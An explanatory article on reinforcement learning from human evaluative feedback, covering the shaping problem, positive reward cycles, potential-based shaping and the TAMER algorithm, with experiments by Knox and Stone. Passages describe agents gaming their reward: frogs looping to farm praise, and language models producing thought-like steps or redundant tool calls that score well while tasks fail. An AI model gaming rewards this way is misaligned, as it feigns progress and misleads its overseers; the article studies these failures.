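# Learning what people want from their feedback on an agent's own actions

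## An agent that is told how well it acted

In learning from evaluative feedback, a person watches an artificial agent act and tells it how good or bad its actions were, without showing it what to do instead. The agent may be a robot, a player in a video game or a program in a chat room. The person, whom researchers call the trainer, answers with a button press, a spoken "yes" or "no", or anything else that a computer can turn into a number. The agent has to work out from these numbers how the trainer wants it to behave. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe the simplest form of the feedback as a single number for how desirable an action was. They say that interpreting this number correctly is one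 of the main challenges of the approach, because the interpretation determines how the agent changes its behaviour.

A dog stands on a path of three tiles that leads to a house. Tile 1 is farthest from the house and tile 3 is at the door. At each step the dog moves one tile forward or back, except that from tile 1 it can only go forward. An episode, or one complete run of the task, ends when the dog enters the house. The trainer wants the dog to walk straight in, and gives +1 for each step towards the house and −0.5 for each step away. This example simplifies a task from *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, in which Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by the path and stay out of the garden.

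### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task of this kind as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, s, and picks an action, a. The dog's state is the tile it is standing on, and its actions are "forward" and "back". The state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future, which the tile does here. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. The target policy is the one the trainer wants the agent to learn, in this case "forward" with probability 1 on every tile.

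In the standard version of the problem there is also a reward function, R(s, a, s′), which gives a number to each step from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. Suppose that a programmer, with no trainer present, gives the dog a reward of 1 for entering the house and 0 for every other step. The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of all the rewards r still to come:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

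The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks a reward for each further step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a dog on tile 1 that walks straight in has a return of 0.81, because two unrewarded steps come before the rewarded one. With γ = 0 the agent is myopic, meaning that it considers only the next reward. On tile 2, this programmer's reward would then give it no reason to prefer forward to back.

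Three more quantities compare situations and choices under a given policy. In the formulas below, E is the average over any randomness in the policy and the environment.

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The state value V is the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. The action value Q is the return it can expect if it takes a particular action in that state and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage A is Q minus V, or how much better the action is than what the policy achieves on average from that state.

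For a dog that always walks forward, V is 0.81 on tile 1, 0.9 on tile 2 and 1 on tile 3. Stepping back from tile 2 has an action value of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, and so an advantage of about −0.17. Stepping forward from tile 2 has an action value of 0.9 and an advantage of zero, because the dog always does that anyway. If the dog instead turned back from tile 2 half the time, the same step forward would have an advantage of about 0.14, though its action value would still be 0.9.

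### The shaping problem

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the reward function determines which policies are optimal. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) replaced the reward function with a human trainer, so that the trainer would have full control over what the agent learns. They write this setting as MDP\R. In what they call the shaping problem, an agent meets a sequence of states and chooses an action in each while the trainer watches. The trainer understands a predefined measure of performance and occasionally sends positive or negative numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on, which correlate with the trainer's assessment of the agent's recent actions. The task is to learn the best possible policy, by that measure, from this information alone.

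"Shaping" here means reinforcing successively better approximations of the behaviour the trainer wants, as in animal training. Reinforcement learning researchers often use the word more narrowly, to mean adding a second signal to a reward that the environment already supplies.

Under this definition, the agent has little information. The trainer signals only occasionally, so many actions get no response, which might mean that the trainer is content or has stopped watching. The signals also lag behind the behaviour they concern. In Knox and Stone's experience, a trainer can mark a single action when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps per second, and the agent must then work out which of its recent actions the signal was about. More fundamentally, the agent cannot measure its own performance. It has to do well by the trainer's private standard, and the definition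 requires only that the signals correlate with the trainer's assessment. Anyone who builds such an agent must therefore supply a feedback model, an assumption about how the trainer's signal depends on what the trainer wants.

Knox and Stone hoped for several benefits in return. An agent with a trainer should need fewer trials than one that learns alone, which matters when a bad trial can do damage, as it can if the agent is a car. Nobody has to program an evaluation function. People without technical training can teach an agent the behaviour they prefer, and can change their minds later.

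### What each method asks of a person

The most familiar alternative is to write the reward function by hand. This takes foresight, because the designer must find a formula whose maximum coincides with what they want. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates the risk with chess. A program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game, so it should be rewarded only for winning. The chapter's general advice is to use reward to communicate what the agent should achieve, not how. The dog's trainer does nearly the reverse, since a +1 for stepping from tile 2 to tile 3 is a comment on how the dog is getting to the house. This is some reason to doubt that a trainer's numbers and a designer's rewards are the same sort of thing.

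In imitation learning, a person performs the task while the agent records their action in each state. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, the agent learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a quadrotor that learned to fly along forest trails. Its training images came from cameras worn on a hiker's head or body, and each image was paired with the direction the hiker walked. Cloning needs no trial and error, but small mistakes carry the agent into situations the demonstrator never met, where its errors compound.

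Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to look for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best available, then trains a policy to maximise that function. The resulting policies are often more robust than cloned ones, but the method has to solve a full reinforcement-learning problem each time its estimate of the reward changes. Like cloning, it also needs a person who can do the task.

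Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT, is easy to confuse with the shaping problem because both rely on human judgements. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, a learned function that predicts which outputs people will favour. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Each person has little to do beyond comparing outputs. An earlier application to games and simulated robots showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and Zhang and colleagues report that feedback could be needed on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. But RLHF turns the judgements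 back into a reward function, and Lambert warns that this function is at best a proxy for the real objective, so developers have to restrain the optimisation.

The shaping problem does not require learning a separate reward model, though the distinction between shaping and RLHF is less clear than the definitions suggest. Knox and Stone's algorithm, TAMER, also fits a model to the trainer's signals, but unlike in RLHF, the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted immediate signal, without adding up future signals. Some newer methods also train language models on preferences without a separate reward model.

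Evaluative feedback requires the trainer to watch the behaviour, tell good from bad and send a signal. People can sometimes do this when they cannot demonstrate the task. A robot may have too many motors to operate with a hand-held control, and flying a simulated helicopter takes an expert, but Knox and Stone argue that a person who can judge the overall quality of the result can still train the agent. They make a similar point against giving the agent explicit advice, since a trainer will sometimes know that the agent did badly without being able to say why. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues compares the trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the professional athlete but whose comments still help.

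Some experimental evidence supports this. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes work from 2018 in which the trainers of a deep-learning version of TAMER were asked to perform the task themselves, and the trained agent outperformed them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trainers' skill at the task does not limit the agent's performance. Their skill at judging presumably still does, since an agent with no other source of information can hardly learn a distinction that its trainers never make. People also struggle to say whether a single movement was good when a simulated body has many joints and no human shape, and may find it easier to choose between two longer stretches of behaviour.

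### From animal training to a virtual kitchen

The psychologist B. F. Skinner had written about training animals by successive approximation before he had done it by hand. In his earlier experiments an apparatus delivered the rewards. According to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the change came in 1943 on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill, where Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl, swatting a wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak. Skinner's 1951 article on teaching animals was the first to use the word "shaping" in print, and the first to describe the clicker, a sound that an animal has learned to associate with food. A sceptical writer from *LOOK* magazine then brought him a Dalmatian called Agnes and asked for a dog that would run up a wall. Skinner taped horizontal stripes to the wall and reinforced jumps to higher and higher ones, using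 the photographer's flash in place of a clicker and following it with meat. It took twenty minutes. (Peterson adds that Skinner was lucky in the breed, as Dalmatians jump.)

Two features of Agnes's training matter for machines. First, the signal depended on how well she was already doing, so a jump that earned a flash early in the session would have earned nothing later. Second, the flash worked because meat came after it. A computer program has no appetite, so a +1 has only the effect that the program's designer gives it.

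Early systems mostly treated feedback as a reward. Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO, had nine possible actions, which included starting a conversation topic, introducing users to each other and beginning a round of word play. Users could reward or punish it with special commands, and it also took a hug or a spank as a weaker signal. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues fed these signals into a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a separate policy for each user. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, so about 95% of its actions drew no response.

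Cobot did learn from the users who made the effort to train it. For one user, who supplied 594 of the signals and liked a word game called a roll call, it learned a policy that chose roll calls with probability 0.99. Yet the average reward, the usual measure of success, fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attribute the fall to users growing bored with what had once amused them, and to users seeing no need to keep rewarding Cobot once it had learned their preferences. The second explanation is a problem for treating the signal as reward, because an agent that has learned what users want can then appear to be failing. The evidence comes from a few devoted trainers in a setting that nobody could reproduce, but they were real users with their own purposes.

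A few years later, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, put a learning agent in a virtual kitchen, where it maximised the discounted sum of a human trainer's signal and the environment's own reward. In a user study, people used the reward signal to comment on what the agent had just done, but they also tried to steer what it would do next, which the designers had not provided for. When the researchers modified the agent to accept such guidance, its learning improved significantly on several measures.

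### What the +1 reports

When the dog steps from tile 2 to tile 3 the trainer gives +1, and there are several things that this number could be.

The trainer's feedback could be a reward for the dog to accumulate. In that case, the dog gains half a point by stepping back and then forward again, even though it ends up where it started. The feedback could instead be the trainer's estimate of how good the step is in the long run. That estimate already accounts for the rest of the way to the house, so the dog need only pick the action with the highest number. The +1 might simply mean "right" and the −0.5 "wrong", so that their sizes carry no information, or the two numbers together might express a preference for one behaviour over the other. The trainer might also be comparing the step with what the dog usually does, as the advantage does. The +1 should then shrink towards zero once the dog has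 stopped turning back.

Ho and colleagues illustrate the difference between a reward and a message with a toddler who gets a sticker for using the toilet. Her parents may think that she loves stickers and will want another. Or they may think that she knows stickers are given for a reason, and will infer from this one that she did the right thing. Seeing them give the sticker once would not show which reason they had.

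Recent work still treats the distinction as basic. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the central theoretical contribution of this line of research as the recognition that human feedback is not a reward in the technical sense. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a person's feedback may concern the agent's mistaken guess about a goal or the limits of acceptable help, as well as a particular action, and cautions against treating these signals as interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues describe simulations from 2017 in which an algorithm's convergence depended critically on whether it received the type of feedback it assumed. The designer therefore has to decide what quantity the trainer's +1 represents before the agent can learn from it.

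## The trainer's signal as a reward to collect

The simplest way to use a trainer's numbers is to use them in place of the reward function and have the agent maximise their discounted sum. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm will then run unchanged. Cobot's designers did more or less this. The approach goes wrong on the three tiles outside the house.

Suppose the dog is on tile 3, at the door. Going in pays 1 and ends the episode, so it is worth exactly 1. The dog could instead step back to tile 2 for −0.5, forward again for +1, back for −0.5, and so on for ever. Its return would be

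−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.5 this is 0, and the dog goes in. With γ = 0.9 it is 0.4 / 0.19, or about 2.11, and the dog gets a higher return by staying outside. The two choices give equal returns when γ² + γ = 1.5, or γ is about 0.82. Above that, a dog that maximises its return will walk to the door and then move back and forth between the last two tiles forever, even though its trainer has praised every step towards the house and criticised every step away.

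A positive reward cycle is a loop that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain in feedback. The trainer can try to make going in worth more than the loop. This takes a reward above 2.11 with γ = 0.9 and above 24.6 with γ = 0.99. With γ = 1, the loop's total reward grows without limit, so no reward for going in is large enough. Punishing a backward step as heavily as a forward step is rewarded would also work here. In a bigger task, the trainer would have to maintain this balance on every loop the agent could find.

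### Bonuses that cannot create a loop

Designers had already had this problem with rewards they wrote themselves. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

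A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add to a reward function without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the bonus

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) likens the potential to a landscape laid over the states. Climbing earns a bonus and coming down again costs one, so no cycle ends in profit. To see why the best policy survives, add up the discounted bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

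(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so the two cancel and only −Φ(s₀) is left. That number depends only on where the agent started, so all the action values in a state shift by the same amount, Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and their order stays the same. Klassen (2016) derives the same identity from the equations that define the best action values, in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. No later step can cancel the last potential in an episode, so it has to be zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that does not have this form may change which policy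 is best.

The dog's trainer does not give feedback of this form. With γ = 1, a potential that gives +1 for the step from tile 2 to tile 3 must give −1 for the step back, but the trainer gives only −0.5.

Getting the balance right would not be enough, because the theorem is about bonuses added to a reward that already expresses what the designer wants, and the shaping problem has no such reward. Suppose that γ is below 1 and the trainer's feedback equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) exactly, with a potential of zero inside the house. The feedback from any state s then sums to −Φ(s) whatever the dog does, by the cancellation above, so a dog that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer one policy to another. A dog that looks only at the next signal can still learn from this feedback about its progress, because steps to states with higher potential get a larger signal.

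### How people use the signal

How much this matters depends on whether real trainers create such loops. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, suspected that they do, because people tend to be generous with reward. In Thomaz and Breazeal's experiments, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive signals than negative ones during the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone checked the feedback of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game, but their trainers still gave them more reward than punishment.

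They also noticed that earlier systems trained by people tended to use low values of γ. When a programmer writes the reward function, γ is rarely below 0.9. Cobot's designers had used 0.7, Thomaz and Breazeal 0.75, and three other teams 0.75, 0.9 and 0.9. Knox and Stone's own agent, TAMER, used 0. The apparent exception, a prosthetic-arm controller with γ = 0.99, took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value. Nobody had remarked on the pattern before, and Knox and Stone had to write to some of the researchers to find out their values. The designers may have kept what worked. On the three tiles, the dog would go in with γ at 0.7 or 0.75 but not at 0.9.

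Knox and Stone first tested the idea on the hill-climbing task, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two slopes to reach the top of one. They used models of the feedback of 19 people who had trained a myopic agent. A new agent treated each model's predictions as its reward, under 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1, in runs of 4,000 episodes. With γ = 1, the agent did well at first, but in the last 500 episodes it never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed, under any of the models. With γ = 0.99, it failed under 18 of the 19 models. Yet under every model it collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the γ = 1 agents and found them all going round in circles.

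However, these trainers had been responding to a myopic agent and might have behaved differently with a far-sighted one. A fair test had to let people see the agent that was learning from their feedback.

### The grid-world experiment

In that test, which first appeared in Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, people recruited online taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves, and the frog moved about once every 0.8 seconds. Trainers pressed one key to send +1 and another to send −1, and could press repeatedly for emphasis. The researchers randomly assigned each trainer a frog with γ equal to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. A session ended when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

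The frog ran an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which does two things at once. One part learns a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's signal for each action in each state, spreading every key press over the last few moves to allow for human reaction time. The other part is value iteration, a standard planning method. It goes through all the cells and updates the value of each one:

V(s) ← maxₐ [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

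Here s′ is the cell that action a leads to. The frog then takes the action with the highest bracketed sum. VI-TAMER swept the whole maze about 40 times per move, so within a few moves of any change in the model, the frog was acting almost optimally for the predicted feedback. If a frog did badly, the likely cause was therefore the objective and not the frog's ability to pursue it.

After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, 7 to 10 at each discount factor. Performance fell steadily as the discount factor γ rose. The number of frogs that reached the water all five times differed clearly between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), less clearly between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03), and not significantly between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7.

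The balance of reward and punishment fits this explanation. At each discount factor γ, every frog that never found the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any frog that did. As γ increased, frogs also needed harsher training to succeed. Every trainer at γ = 0 gave mostly positive feedback, whereas most trainers at γ = 0.99 and above gave mostly negative feedback. One trainer at γ = 0.9 said that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

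Knox and Stone then searched the 42 learned feedback models for positive reward cycles and found at least one in 35 of them, or 83.3%. (The article also gives 86.6%, which does not match the count.) Even among trainers who gave mostly punishment, half created such a cycle. The seven who did not all gave less than 0.63 points of reward per point of punishment. The groups were small, and the count shows what would happen at γ = 1, not that a cycle caused each failure at lower values. But the problem appeared in two quite different tasks, and it would be hard to explain without these cycles why the most-praised frogs did worst.

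One solution is to make every signal negative, so that the agent tries to finish as quickly as it can. Knox and Stone rejected this because the designer would have to know in advance that every way of finishing is a good one. For example, a frog that loses a point per move would jump into a pit if the pit were closer than the goal.

Developers of language models face a related problem when they reward each step of a model's work as well as the final result. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that when training added up the scores for each step, a model learned to produce steps that looked like thinking, which scored well, at the expense of solving the problem. The paper replaces the sum with a minimum. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) describes training a model to edit film trailers while another AI model scored every turn. When these scores had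 a fixed weight throughout training, the editor made more and more redundant tool calls. Its turn-by-turn scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and produced worse results. Phasing the scores out partway through training avoided this and gave a better final result (0.447 overall) than never using them (0.413). The parallel is only partial, since the judge was not a person and the training compared each turn's score with those of other attempts at the same task, so the editor was not simply accumulating points. Still, the result suggests that a signal that is useful guidance early in training can be a poor reward for an agent to accumulate.

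### Letting the task restart

All of this assumes that reaching the goal ends the episode, which makes the goal unattractive because the agent then receives no more praise. Knox and Stone therefore tried a version in which the task never ends. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start, and whatever it earns from then on counts towards the value of reaching the goal.

For the dog, this means that walking into the house returns it to tile 1. The trainer gives the same feedback as before, but a dog that always goes forward now earns +1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ).

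| γ | Go in, episode ends | Go in, task restarts | Step back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 3.33 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 24.6 |

The loop still earns a positive return, but the route through the house earns a higher one at every discount factor. The trainer's general leniency also stops mattering in a task that never ends, because adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy and doesn't change their ranking. In a task with an ending, the agent collects the constant only for as long as it avoids the end.

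With 107 new trainers, the results in the maze changed accordingly. Frogs with discount factors (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now did about equally well, and those with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. Only frogs with γ = 1, which makes little sense in a task without an end, did worse, and the difference was marginal (p = 0.057). Frogs that received proportionally more praise no longer did worse, and for γ up to 0.9 they did better. A stronger group of trainers does not seem to explain the improvement, because restarting cannot affect a frog with γ = 0, and those frogs did somewhat worse than in the first experiment, though not significantly.

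Knox and Stone describe this as the first case of an agent learning to maximise long-term reward from a live human trainer, at least with time steps of ordinary length. So a reward-maximising agent can learn from a trainer's signals if the designer changes how the task is presented to the agent.

### Conveying the goal as well as the steps

If γ makes little difference to success in a restarting task, a designer might as well choose γ = 0, which takes far less computation. The argument for a far-sighted agent is that a trainer can tell it more. A trainer can only tell a myopic agent which action to take in each state, and so has to manage every step. With a far-sighted agent, the trainer could give +1 at the goal and nothing anywhere else, and leave the agent to work out the route. An agent that has learned the goal can find a new route when the old one is blocked, and might find a better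 route than the trainer knew.

This does not mean that people use the signal this way. A trainer who gives +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one is telling the agent only which steps are correct, even if the agent is far-sighted, and participants described strategies like this. Knox and Stone therefore tested what the frogs had learned, using only frogs that had reached the water five times within 300 steps.

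They first placed each frog in ten cells off the best route, which it might never have visited during training, and gave it 100 steps to find the water. Frogs with higher discount factors found it more often. Of the 19 successful frogs with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten cells. The frogs may have had different amounts of experience in those cells, so this does not clearly show that they had learned where the water was.

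The researchers then blocked the best route at a cell close to the water. Of the 19 frogs with γ = 0.99, 9 found another way there, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at γ = 0 or 0.7. This is better evidence that the far-sighted frogs had learned something about the goal, since the steps their trainers had taught them no longer led to it. But more than half of them still failed, so the feedback conveyed the goal only in part.

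The choice of discount factor is therefore a trade-off. A myopic agent avoids loops and follows the trainer's instructions closely, but has little else to guide it when those instructions stop working. A far-sighted agent can learn what the instructions were for, but only if the designer has first removed the incentive to loop.

### Planning close to home

VI-TAMER could update every cell of its maze 40 times per move because there were only 30 cells. This is impossible in a large task, so most practical algorithms concentrate on states the agent has visited or could soon reach. To test the effect of that restriction, Knox and Stone built a variant, aVI-TAMER, that simulates possible routes of up to 40 steps from the frog's current position and updates only the values along them. They kept the settings that had worked well before, a γ of 0.99 and a task that restarts.

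The variant did much worse. Its median frog took 250 steps to first find the water, compared with 70 with full sweeps, and far fewer frogs reached it ten times (p = 0.0001). The variant also made fewer updates per move, but the researchers doubt that this explains the gap, because quadrupling the updates would have deepened its exhaustive search by less than one step.

The proposed explanation again starts with trainers giving mostly positive feedback. Because all values start at zero, the cells around the frog soon have higher values than the distant cells it has never updated. The frog therefore stays among those cells and updates them even more. The trainer cannot correct this, because they cannot praise a move towards the water that the frog never makes. Maps of the learned values support this explanation, with many distant cells still at zero.

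An obvious remedy is to start with high values everywhere, so that unexplored cells look attractive. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, give two reasons why this is hard to do with a human trainer. The agent would explore everything, including much that the trainer had just told it not to do, and would seem incapable of learning. The agent's model of the trainer's feedback also keeps changing, so the agent would have to either reset its values at every step and forget what it had worked out, or set them once and lose the benefit later. The later article suggests that starting with only mildly high values might work, but does not test it.

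Restarting the task gave this variant no clear advantage in overall performance, but it may have made good behaviour last longer. Of the frogs that completed the maze by the shortest route, 4 of 11 in the restarting task later got worse, compared with 7 of 9 in the version that ended (p = 0.09). On the hill-climbing task, where the learner also updated values mainly near its own position, restarting made episodes about 153 steps shorter at γ = 0.99, but performance still got steadily worse as γ rose above 0.7.

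A final experiment added a pit nearer to the start than the water, so that constant punishment would no longer teach the frog to hurry to the water. Planning with full sweeps in a restarting task again worked best. In the version where episodes ended, the frogs that planned only locally reached the water ten times more often than those that planned almost perfectly (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the local planners were worse at finding loops that collected positive reward. When the objective is wrong, a better planning algorithm may therefore make the trainer's results worse.

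These findings come from two simple tasks and one kind of interface, and Knox and Stone warn that different instructions or a different mapping from keys to numbers might change the results. They advise that if a trainer might want to teach an agent to reach a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or experience the task as never ending. For practical applications, where planning over every state is usually infeasible, they recommend learning myopically.

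## The trainer's signal as a judgement of long-run worth

In most tasks, actions have later consequences, which a myopic agent ignores. In TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), the trainer accounts for these consequences instead. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer can consider an action's long-term effects and still respond within moments of seeing it. The agent then only has to learn which actions the trainer rates highly in each state, and can immediately take the one with the best rating.

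If this is right, the trainer does much of the hard part of reinforcement learning. An agent that learns chess from wins and losses has to work out which of its many moves deserve credit for a win. An expert who says "good" straight after a strong move has already worked that out. The agent then has a supervised learning problem, where it learns from examples of states, actions and signals to predict the signal for a new state and action.

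### What TAMER predicts

Knox and Stone suppose that the trainer's feedback follows some function H(s, a). The agent's estimate of this function, Ĥ(s, a), predicts the signal for a single action, not the sum of future signals. They accept that a reinforcement-learning algorithm might be able to use H as a reward function, but consider the extra computation unnecessary because H already defines a policy.

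Other researchers describe the feedback as an estimate of Q*, the action value for an agent that acts in the best possible way from then on. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, suggest this interpretation, and the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues similarly treats the feedback as a value under a fixed, ideal policy. This is a claim about what the trainer's number means, and the algorithm needs something weaker. For the dog on tile 2, with the programmer's reward and γ = 0.9, Q* is 0.9 for going forward and about 0.73 for going back. The trainer gives 1 and −0.5. The numbers disagree, but both put "forward" first, so the dog goes the right way. In general, the agent makes the same choices as it would with perfect knowledge of H as long as, in every state,

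Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies TAMER as "reward replacement", because the agent maximises predicted human feedback in place of a task reward. This is compatible with treating the feedback as a judgement of long-run worth, since an agent with γ = 0 behaves identically whether its designer calls the number a reward or a value. But because the agent doesn't look ahead, the trainer's feedback has to account for an action's later consequences. If the trainer praises actions only because they look good at the moment, the agent will learn to take them regardless of where they lead.

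### The algorithm

At every time step, a TAMER agent does the following:

1. It collects any feedback, h, that the trainer has given since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, it subtracts its prediction from h to get an error.
3. It moves the prediction part of the way towards h, using a step size α between 0 and 1: Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)].
4. It observes the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

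Suppose all the dog's predictions start at 0 and α is 0.5. On tile 2 the dog happens to step back, and the trainer gives −0.5. The prediction for stepping back falls to −0.25, so the next time the dog is on tile 2, stepping forward has the higher prediction and the dog tries it. The trainer gives +1, and the prediction for stepping forward rises to 0.5.

The dog has tried something new without any rule telling it to explore. Knox and Stone found that their tasks needed no such rule, because a good trainer keeps punishing an unwanted action until the learner predicts better feedback for another one. The trainer's feedback would not be enough if the trainer did not know about the best action.

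The update in step 3 is for an agent that stores a separate number for each state and action. Knox and Stone's agents instead computed Ĥ as a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and adjusted the weights. Feedback in one state therefore also changed the predictions for similar states, including ones the agent had never visited.

A TAMER agent learns nothing when the trainer is silent, because the meaning of silence is unclear. If satisfied users stop giving rewards, as some of Cobot's users did, its predictions don't change.

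### Sharing out a late signal

In a fast task, the agent will have taken several more actions by the time the trainer presses a key. TAMER handles this with a probability distribution, f, over the trainer's delay. If an action began t₂ seconds before the signal and ended t₁ seconds before it, its credit is the probability that the signal was about that action:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₁ to x = t₂

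The credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone give no credit to the last 0.2 seconds, because studies of reaction times suggest that people cannot respond faster than that.

In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The agent multiplies its prediction for each action by the action's credit, adds up the results and compares the total with h. It then adjusts its weights in proportion to the credit. This method assumes that each signal is about a single action. Knox and Stone acknowledge that this will sometimes be wrong, but they expect little harm because the credit is spread over several actions.

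### Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks with opposite difficulties. Tetris has a huge number of states, but the agent chose a placement less than once per second, so trainers could respond to individual actions. Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task, has a state of only two numbers, but the actions came too fast to judge one by one. Trainers used one key for reward and another for punishment, and nobody told them how the agent learned. In each task, at least a quarter of the trainers could not program.

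Nine people trained Tetris agents with TAMER, after two practice runs each. By the third game, their agents cleared a mean of 65.89 lines. The best of the other methods that Knox and Stone list had reached 5 lines by then, although its designers had rejected an unstable version that reached about 42. Policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly and keep the changes that score well, eventually did far better than TAMER. A genetic algorithm averaged 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, though it had learned nothing in the first 500, and another method averaged 348,895 after 5,000.

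Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent any better. The trainers' judgement or the simple linear model may have limited the agent's performance, and the experiment cannot show which.

Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents for three runs of 20 episodes, the first for practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, one tuned for performance over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and then did about as well as it did. The agents of the five best trainers consistently beat both versions, while those of the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a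 computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

Knox and Stone conclude from these results that an agent trained by a person reaches a good policy after very few attempts, but that a well-tuned agent learning alone will probably perform better in the end.

### When praise makes an action less likely

TAMER treats every signal as a measurement of the same fixed quantity, and this can make praise backfire. Suppose that a trainer wants an agent to stay where it is, and at first presses the reward key several times in quick succession whenever it does. The agent's prediction for "stay" reaches 5, and its prediction for "forward" is 3. The agent correctly stays, and the trainer, who now regards this as routine, presses the key once. With a step size of 0.6, the new prediction for "stay" is

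5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6

This is below 3, so the agent moves forward even though the trainer has praised it for staying. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure consistently in a robot trained with TAMER.

A smaller step size only delays the problem. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction falls to 4.2, 3.56, 3.05 and then 2.64, so the agent gives up the right action after the fourth press instead of the first.

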